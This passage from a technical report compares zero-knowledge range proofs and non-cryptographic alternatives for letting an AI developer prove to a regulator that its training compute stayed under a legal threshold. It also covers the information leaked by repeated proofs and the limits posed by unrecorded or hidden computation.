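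Christ and colleagues write that Groth16 takes roughly ten times as long to prove and check as tailored range proofs. But in their figures, it takes only about three times as long as Bulletproofs to prove and 1.6 times as long to check, and it is quicker to check than BFGW.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) reports timings for a widely used Bulletproofs library on one 2.1 GHz virtual processor. A 64-bit proof of 672 bytes took 11.5 milliseconds to make and 1.78 to check, so checking was almost a third faster than on the 24-core server. A difference of a millisecond between two methods may therefore be due only to the software. A 32-bit range is enough if the operator counts in units of 10^17 FLOPs. It cut the Bulletproofs times to 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.02 to check, but Groth16 gains almost nothing from a shorter range.

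### General-purpose proofs

Two studies from August 2026 compare Groth16 and PLONK on the same statement. One of them, *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, used a circuit of 73 constraints, about the size of a 64-bit range check. The Groth16 proof was 256 bytes, probably because the software wrote out both coordinates of each curve point. The PLONK proof was 768 bytes and took 220 milliseconds to check. The study also reports that a 1,056-byte Bulletproof took 1.5 seconds to check. That time is over 800 times Gopalakrishna's figure for a 64-bit range, so it is poor evidence about Bulletproofs in general.

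*ShadowPath* (2026) tested a much larger statement about the status of a digital credential. The Groth16 proof was 484 bytes and took 2.1 seconds to make and 7.55 milliseconds to check. The PLONK proof was 1,352 bytes and took 25.6 seconds to make and 9.6 milliseconds to check. In this test, PLONK's reusable setup made proving twelve times slower but had little effect on checking time.

Lookups can reduce a PLONK prover's work. Yu's Plookup proofs were 672 bytes, not counting the surrounding circuit. A basic PLONK proof adds 560 bytes, for a total of about 1.2 kB, but a single proof that combines the two should be somewhat shorter.

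Hash-based proofs are larger but can be quick to check. *zk-DEAP* (2026), a protocol for adding up encrypted data, compared an 8-bit Bulletproof with a SNARK and a STARK, a type of hash-based proof, though the three proofs did not cover the same statement. The complete package took 924 bytes for the Bulletproof, 1,981 for the SNARK and 18,803 for the STARK. An 8-bit Bulletproof alone takes 480 bytes, so nearly half of its package is other data. The Bulletproof and the STARK each took 1.1 to 1.2 milliseconds to check, and the SNARK took 9.7. The Bulletproof was the fastest to make, at 2.24 milliseconds on average, and the SNARK was the slowest.

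*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports a similar pattern for one transformer block. Switching from elliptic-curve commitments to hash-based ones increased the proof size from about 0.9 MB to 6.56 MB but cut the checking time from about 6 seconds to 2.4 seconds. The two versions also used different number fields, so the commitments may not account for the whole difference.

Proofs that cover other proofs can be much smaller. Peigné and colleagues estimate that their combined training proof would be 200 kB, but they have not built the system.

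Lattice-based range proofs are another option. Their security depends on the difficulty of finding solutions with small entries to large systems of linear equations. Researchers expect this problem to remain hard for quantum computers, unlike the discrete logarithm problem behind Bulletproofs. The setup is transparent, but the proofs that Christ and colleagues list range from 5.9 kB for 32 bits to 93 kB for 64 bits. The commitments are also harder to add. Some of these schemes commit to a list of bits, and adding two such lists can produce a 2, which is not a valid entry, so a regulator could not simply combine 16,384 of these commitments into a total.

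The table lists the methods by proof size. Times for different rows often come from different machines.

| Method | Proof size | Time to check | Time to make | Setup | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 192 bytes | 4 ms | 34 ms | Trusted, per circuit | Christ and colleagues |
| HashWires | 199–263 bytes | 0.002–0.01 ms | 0.06–0.19 ms | No ceremony, but a trusted issuer | Christ and colleagues |
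| Sharp | 389 bytes | 0.75 ms | 1.17 ms | Transparent | Christ and colleagues |
| Bulletproofs++ | 416 bytes | 0.9 ms | 4 ms | Transparent | Eagen and colleagues |
| BFGW with KZG | 576 bytes | 5.7 ms | 12.6 ms | Trusted, universal | Christ and colleagues |
| Bulletproofs | 672–675 bytes | 0.94–2.51 ms | 6.5–12 ms | Transparent | Christ and colleagues; Gopalakrishna |
| PLONK with lookups | About 1.2 kB | About 10 ms | 25.6 s for a much larger statement, without lookups | Trusted, universal | Yu; *ShadowPath* |
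| Hash-based, small statement | 18.8 kB | 1.1–1.2 ms | Over 2.24 ms, but less than the same study's SNARK | Transparent | *zk-DEAP* |
| Lattice-based | 93 kB | Not reported | Not reported | Transparent | Christ and colleagues |
| Hash-based, training proof | About 200 kB (estimate) | Not reported | About 7 hours for a full training step on 1,024 GPUs (estimate) | Transparent | Peigné and colleagues |

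Christ and colleagues mark Sharp's main variants as transparent in their table of properties, but list Sharp under trusted setup in their flowchart for choosing a scheme. Only the variant that uses an RSA group needs a trusted setup.

### One total from bounded counters

If signed hardware bounds the counters, the operator needs only one range proof, for the slack. For this proof, Groth16 is 480 bytes shorter than a Bulletproof but takes longer to make and to check. To check it, the regulator computes a few pairings, which combine points from two related groups and take much longer than ordinary curve arithmetic. The number of pairings is the same for 65 constraints as for 65 million, so they are worthwhile only for a large circuit.

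Proving time also has a large fixed component. In Christ and colleagues' tests, doubling the range from 32 to 64 bits added at most 2.4 milliseconds to a proving time of over 30 milliseconds. Opening a Pedersen commitment in the circuit takes about five times as many constraints as opening a Poseidon commitment, but proofs using either one took almost equally long to generate.

Groth16 also needs public parameters with several curve points for each constraint. Opening the combined commitment and checking the range takes 1,264 constraints, so the parameters take up a few hundred kilobytes. If an operator sent one proof a day, Groth16's smaller proofs would take about two years to save that many bytes. The regulator can check a proof without the full parameters, but someone has to run the ceremony that generates them, and others have to check the ceremony.

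The 480-byte saving is also about 0.03 percent of the data the regulator receives. The fleet's 16,384 commitments take about 0.5 MB, and a 64-byte signature on each adds another 1 MB.

Sharp looks better than Bulletproofs here because its proofs are smaller and faster to check, and it needs the same kind of setup. Its guarantee is looser, but that does no harm when the counters are bounded. However, Christ and colleagues caution that a reliable library can matter more than a mild gain in efficiency, and they describe Bulletproofs as the most widely used range proof in practice.

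### A check on every counter

Groth16 proofs are faster to check than Bulletproofs once there are more than a few ranges. Gopalakrishna measured 2.9 milliseconds to check an aggregated Bulletproof for two 64-bit ranges, 4.3 for four and 7.4 for eight. A Groth16 proof takes about 4 milliseconds however many ranges are in the circuit, not counting some work on the commitments.

Groth16's advantage depends on putting all the counters in one circuit. With a separate Groth16 proof for each of the 16,384 counters, the regulator would receive 3.1 MB and need about 66 seconds to check the proofs one at a time. Separate Bulletproofs would take 11 MB and 41 seconds.

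| Approach for 16,384 counters | Proof data | Checking time | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs in groups of 64 | 270 kB | 1.4 s | Transparent |
| One aggregated Bulletproof | 1.6 kB | 14–24 s | Transparent |
| One aggregated Bulletproofs++ proof | 1.3 kB | About 4 s | Transparent |
| One Groth16 proof | 192 bytes plus a short linking proof | Under 1 s | Trusted, per circuit |
| One PLONK proof with lookups | About 1.2 kB plus a short linking proof | Under 1 s | Trusted, universal |

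All the checking times are estimates from smaller tests. The 14 seconds for one aggregated Bulletproof comes from Gopalakrishna's rate of 0.86 milliseconds per range in a group of 16, and the 24 seconds comes from older measurements by Bünz and colleagues. The Bulletproofs++ figure assumes that the speed-up Eagen and colleagues measured for 32 ranges still holds. For the two SNARKs, most of the checking time is spent combining the 16,384 commitments with random weights to link them to the circuit. The methods in the three Bulletproof rows also need a separate proof for the slack, while the SNARKs can include it in the circuit.

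Groth16 therefore has the smallest proofs and the shortest checking time, but the commitments still take 0.5 MB, so the total data shrinks by a smaller proportion than the proofs do. With Groth16 instead of Bulletproofs in groups of 64, the regulator would receive about a third less data and save about a second of checking.

An operator that makes its own commitments could avoid the 0.5 MB by committing to the whole list of counters at once. In *Rarus*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed a range proof for such commitments, which encode the list as a polynomial. The proof size and checking time stay constant as the list grows. They tested it on 16,384 values of 64 bits and found it 20 times faster than Bulletproofs. If that ratio applies to proving on the machine Bünz and colleagues used, the six and a half minutes estimated for the fleet would fall to about 20 seconds.

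*DekartProof* (Boneh, Datta and colleagues, 2025) presents another range proof for a whole committed list. It also allows upper limits that are not one less than a power of two. With either scheme, the operator would also have to prove that the committed total is the sum of the list. Accelerators could no longer commit to their own counters separately, and KZG commitments would require a trusted setup.

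### A limit check inside a larger SNARK

If the operator already has to prove something else about the total, adding the limit check to the same circuit takes 65 constraints, or four lookups if the circuit already has a 16-bit table. This does not make a Groth16 proof longer, and the regulator's checking time hardly changes. Hafezi and colleagues similarly say that lookup arguments have little use alone but become powerful when combined with other proofs about the same data.

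In the design by Peigné and colleagues, the proof of one full training step for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B has about 2.6 × 10^13 constraints. They estimate that making this proof would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. The limit check needs fewer than 100 of the constraints, so the choice of range-check method would not noticeably change the cost.

A separate Bulletproof would add only 672 bytes to the 200 kB proof. Connecting the two proofs is the larger difficulty, because the hash-based circuit would have to emulate elliptic-curve arithmetic to show that both use the same total. The combined system would also rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, an assumption the hash-based proof avoids. Christ and colleagues also suggest using the larger system's own SNARK for the range check, even though a dedicated range proof is more efficient.

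The order of preference is therefore nearly the reverse of the order for a single total. A general-purpose SNARK is wasteful for one range check, but if it is already being used to prove other things, including the range check adds almost no extra work.

### When bytes and milliseconds matter

A regulator that receives one proof a month from each operator can ignore these differences. Zhou and Chau designed VeRange because of blockchain fees. Those fees do not affect a regulator, but other practical limits could.

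Suppose the operator proves a range for every counter every hour and the regulator keeps the proofs and commitments for a year. Separate Bulletproofs would take up 96 GB, and rechecking them one at a time, at 1.78 milliseconds each, would take 71 hours on one processor core. Aggregating the proofs in groups of 64 would reduce this to 2.4 GB and about three and a half hours. One aggregate proof per hour would reduce storage to 14 MB, but rechecking would take up to 58 hours. The commitments would add 4.6 GB in every case. An ordinary disk could hold any of these archives, so checking time matters more than size if the regulator supervises many fleets. If the operator proved a range for only one total each hour, a year of Bulletproofs would take up 6 MB and could be rechecked in about 16 seconds.

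A secure site might let inspectors take out only what fits in a few printed QR codes. The largest standard QR code holds 2,953 bytes, enough for a Bulletproof, a Groth16 proof or a PLONK proof with lookups. An 18.8 kB hash-based package would need seven codes, and a 200 kB proof would need 68. The fleet's commitments would need 178 codes, so a device the regulator trusts would have to combine them on site. An operator might also want short proofs for its own security, because an insider could hide secrets in the random numbers that go into a proof.

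**Small verification devices.** On a security chip a thousand times slower than Christ and colleagues' server, checking one 64-bit Bulletproof would take 2.5 seconds and checking a Groth16 proof would take 4 seconds. Memory could be a tighter limit. Checking a single Bulletproof uses 130 public elements, or about 4 kB, but checking the fleet's aggregate proof uses 2.1 million, or 67 MB. The chip could regenerate these elements from their seed instead of storing them, but that would take longer. A Groth16 check needs only a short key, so it suits a small device that has to check proofs about large circuits.

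Hardware evidence could take up more space than all of these proofs. Gopalakrishna notes that an attestation document, which provides a secure chip's evidence of what software it runs, takes several kilobytes, compared with 608 bytes for a 32-bit Bulletproof. If all 16,384 accelerators sent one, the documents would total tens of megabytes.

### Weighing transparency against size

A larger proof takes a little more storage or time, but a compromised setup can let someone forge a proof that a total is below the limit when it isn't. The regulator could not find forged proofs by rechecking its archive, because they pass the same checks as genuine ones.

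Taking part in the ceremony protects the regulator, but auditors or governments that join later would have to trust the original participants. With a universal setup, a newcomer can add its own contribution once and use the updated parameters for all later circuits, whereas Groth16 would require a new ceremony for each circuit. The regulator could also reuse existing KZG parameters. Christ and colleagues point out that Ethereum has already run a ceremony to generate them. Using those parameters would avoid organising a new ceremony, but the regulator would have to trust at least one of Ethereum's participants.

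For a single total, a Bulletproof is 480 bytes larger than a Groth16 proof, and saving those bytes hardly justifies the risk of forgery that comes with a trusted setup. For 16,384 separately committed counters, avoiding a trusted setup adds about 270 kB and a second of checking if the operator uses groups of 64. An ordinary computer can handle that easily, but it could be too much for a security chip or a few printed codes. For a proof of a whole training run, a transparent hash-based system adds perhaps 200 kB, which is minor compared with the work of making the proof.

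In 2024, Christ and colleagues knew of no practical range proof that combined a transparent setup, a constant proof size and full soundness. For a single total, such a scheme could save at most a few hundred bytes. It would help more with thousands of counters, if the checking work also stayed small.

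## Does the regulator need a zero-knowledge range proof at all?

A regulator needs a range proof only if the operator will not reveal its total and there is no person or device they both trust to compare it with the limit. *Do You Need a Zero Knowledge Proof?* (Ernstberger, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2024) contains a flow chart for such decisions. Two of its questions are whether a trusted entity could do the computation and whether incentives are enough to keep the prover honest. The parties can do without a cryptographic proof if the answer to either question is yes, and for a compute total both answers could be yes.

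### Simpler ways to check the total

The operator could tell the regulator the total in confidence. If it had already committed to the total, it would also open the commitment. The operator would then have to trust every official and computer system that holds the figure, for as long as a rival would find it useful.

Disclosing the total also lets the regulator check whether it is plausible. In the running example, 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 67 days is 40 percent of what 16,384 accelerators could do at full speed, which is plausible for training. If the operator had reported 10^25, the accelerators would have averaged 11 percent of full speed, and the regulator would have reason to ask why. Both totals are under 10^26, so a range proof would not distinguish them.

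Petrie and colleagues suggest letting the verifier's representative read detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. This protects long logs, but not a compute total such as 3.8 × 10^25, which is easy to remember. It would be safer to have a computer check the total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes trusted clusters, which the verifier supplies and secures while the prover controls what leaves the room. Such a cluster could take the total as input and output only whether it is below the limit.

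A regulator can sometimes count chips instead of requiring a range proof. Even at full speed, the example fleet needs about 71 days to reach 10^26 operations, so a regulator that knows the number of accelerators and the start date needs no further evidence before then. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly propose excluding facilities that are too small for a large training run. They emphasise that physical inspections and other forms of access can often replace technical methods that are not yet feasible.

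A trusted device could also add up the compute and compare the total with the limit. The guarantee processors in the flexHEG proposal would do this using signed receipts for the operations each device contributed. The regulator has to trust the hardware, the firmware, the supply chain and the signing keys, and the operator has to trust that the device sends out nothing but the result. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips are robust enough. They point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. They expect separate monitoring devices to be easier to secure.

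The operator could report only a coarse band, such as "between 10^25 and 10^26". This hides the exact figure, but an unchecked band is as easy to falsify as any other self-reported number. An auditor who sees the total could check the band, a device could sign it, or the operator could give two range proofs, one for each bound.

| Arrangement | The operator must trust | The regulator must trust | The regulator learns |
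|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential disclosure | The regulator's secrecy | The counters | The exact total |
| Comparison on a trusted cluster | Its own control over what leaves the room | The counters and the computer it supplied | Under the limit or not |
| Device signature | The device not to leak | The counters and the devices that add and compare | Under the limit or not |
| Self-reported band | The regulator's secrecy, if the band is sensitive | The operator | A band, if the report is true |
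| Range proof | The proof software and its random numbers | The counters and the proof system | Under the limit or not |

Incentives could replace some of this checking. The operator could commit to its total, state that it is under the limit, and open the commitment if randomly audited. Ernstberger and colleagues describe a blockchain equivalent, in which results stand unless a challenger shows fraud within a set period. With a 10 percent chance of an audit each month, an operator that made false statements for a year would have a 72 percent chance of being audited at least once. That might deter a company that faces a large fine, but perhaps not a state that expects a strategic advantage.

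### When a range proof adds something

A range proof helps most when the operator distrusts the regulator and the regulator distrusts any device that would do the adding. The regulator multiplies the accelerators' commitments itself, so it needs to trust only the devices that do the counting. If one device added up the whole fleet, an operator that compromised it could sign any total. A range proof also lets several governments check the same claim without seeing the total, which could leak from any government that received it in confidence.

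Ernstberger and colleagues caution that SNARKs are often a poor choice when there is only one verifier, because the prover's work can outweigh the benefit of a short proof. Their example is neural-network inference, which takes a lot of computation to prove. A range proof on one total takes milliseconds, so their objection matters little here. A better reason for a regulator to avoid a range proof is that it adds software that can fail. Earlier systems had missing range checks and faulty hashes.

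Ernstberger and colleagues consider simple hash checks or access logs sufficient in a high-trust setting. A domestic regulator with audit powers and a legal duty of secrecy may be close to that setting. Rival states are not, although Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that enough trust between states could make flexHEGs unnecessary.

Ernstberger and colleagues also warn that a proof alone does not separate the parties' roles. In some services, the same company can run the prover and write the verifier. A regulator that checks proofs with the operator's software would have the same problem.

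### What repeated answers reveal

The zero-knowledge property applies to each proof separately. Each proof still reveals that its statement is true, and a regulator can combine many true statements. Peigné and colleagues therefore list the accept-or-reject outcome as public.

An operator with a total of 3.8 × 10^25 can prove that it is under 10^26 but not that it is under 10^25. These are the American and European thresholds, so answering for both reveals that the total lies between them. Answers for limits of 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 would narrow the range to between those two numbers. If the regulator could choose each limit after seeing the previous answer, it could halve the range every time. Ten answers would locate the total to within 10^23 operations, or about 0.3 percent of its value. If the operator counted in units of 10^9 operations, 57 answers would reveal the total exactly.

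The regulator can also learn from an operator's refusal to give a proof. The operator might have an innocent reason, such as losing the random numbers for its commitments. But Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Even without such a rule, if a proof exempts operators from legal duties, nearly everyone who can give one will do so, and not giving one will suggest that the total is over the limit.

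Monthly proofs can reveal an operator's pace. Suppose the example fleet continues at the rate of the Llama run and proves every 30 days that its running total is under 10^26. It reaches the limit on about day 177, so it passes on day 150 and fails on day 180. If the regulator assumes a steady pace, it can calculate that the fleet performs between 5.6 × 10^23 and 6.7 × 10^23 operations a day. From that rate, it can narrow the total on day 67, which the operator wanted to hide, to between 3.7 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25.

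Fixed schedules and fixed limits reduce this leakage. An operator that sent a proof whenever it began a large run would disclose its start dates, but if proofs are due on set dates, their timing reveals nothing. A yearly proof would have shown only that the fleet exceeded the limit at some point that year, but the regulator might have learned of it six months late.

The rules should also list every limit in advance and prevent the regulator from asking about others, because each extra limit can narrow down the total. One limit divides the possible totals into two bands, and four divide them into five. The rules should also fix in advance which groups of accelerators and time periods the regulator can ask about. Otherwise, since anyone can multiply the commitments, a regulator could ask for a proof about a single data centre or a single week. If the law later lowers the limit, proofs about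 old totals should still use the old limit, or each change will reveal a little more about those totals.

### The cost of knowing that the total is true

Proving that a committed total is under a limit takes only milliseconds. Establishing that the committed total matches the operations the chips performed is much harder.

One approach is to prove the training computation itself. Baker and colleagues, as cited by Peigné and colleagues, estimate an overhead of about 5 × 10^5 times the training and expect the method to expose the model's architecture. For a $100 million training run, that overhead would cost about $50 trillion at the same computing prices.

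Proofs of narrower tasks already require less computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports a system for proving low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on a single GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed set of weights achieves a claimed result on chosen test sequences, without proving the training steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, regardless of how many steps the training took. The method is unsuitable for a compute limit because an operator could give the same proof whether the weights took 10^25 or 10^26 operations to train.

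Peigné and colleagues project an overhead of 2 to 10 percent for training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The overhead is this low mostly because of sampling. Even within a step that the auditor selects, the operator proves only randomly chosen results, which takes roughly a hundred thousand times fewer constraints than proving the whole step exactly. Sampling therefore gives a weaker guarantee than proving every operation.

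Most of the remaining overhead comes from making training exactly repeatable, so the operator can reproduce a step the auditor asks about. Computers round floating-point numbers after each addition, so adding them in a different order can change the result. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, fixing the order slowed training by 1.6 percent for sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent for sequences of 8,192.

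The projection leaves out tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each layer's work among the chips in a server. With current software, making tensor parallelism repeatable reduces communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné and colleagues propose custom software to avoid most of this loss.

They expect under-declared computation to take less work to detect than other kinds of cheating, because a larger model, more data or extra steps would leave traces. Extra layers, for example, would make the committed gradients (the signals used to adjust the weights) inconsistent with the declared model. If the operator used twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks would catch it with 99 percent probability. If it used 10 percent more than it declared, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same probability.

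Peigné and colleagues estimate that checks aimed only at compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for proofs of 500 to 1,000 complete training steps. But the design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which can add substantial computation after pre-training, or training across several data centres.

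### Operations that no counter recorded

A valid range proof covers only the operations that the counters recorded. Suppose the operator proves that its fleet's total of 3.8 × 10^25 is under the limit, but performs another 7 × 10^25 operations at a site the regulator does not know about. The true total is 1.08 × 10^26, which is over the limit, but the first fleet's commitments are unchanged, so the proof is still valid. A proof can also pass wrongly if the counters read low. If they record only half the operations, a true total of 1.5 × 10^26 becomes a committed total of 7.5 × 10^25, which is under the limit.

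Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks:

- checking that declared uses of compute took place as described
- checking that those uses follow the rules
- ruling out undeclared work in known data centres
- ruling out undeclared data centres.

A range proof helps only with checking that the committed total is below the limit. An operator that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole system as only as strong as its weakest check. If the regulator has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, even a range proof that is practically impossible to forge does not raise that chance.

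With a register of chips, the regulator could require one commitment from every registered accelerator and would notice if any were missing. Finding unregistered chips requires other methods. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting random samples of chips from manufacture to disposal, protecting whistleblowers and using national intelligence. The example fleet would be only about 1 percent of the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024.

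At known data centres, power meters could reveal large amounts of undeclared work, because the chips would use more electricity than the declared jobs need. These measurements are imprecise, so a small excess could go unnoticed.

An operator could also hide computation by doing part of the work on uncounted chips and importing the results as ordinary training examples. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem for their receipts, though they think it is probably solvable. Until it is solved, a device's count could be correct for its own chip and still omit much of the computation behind the model.
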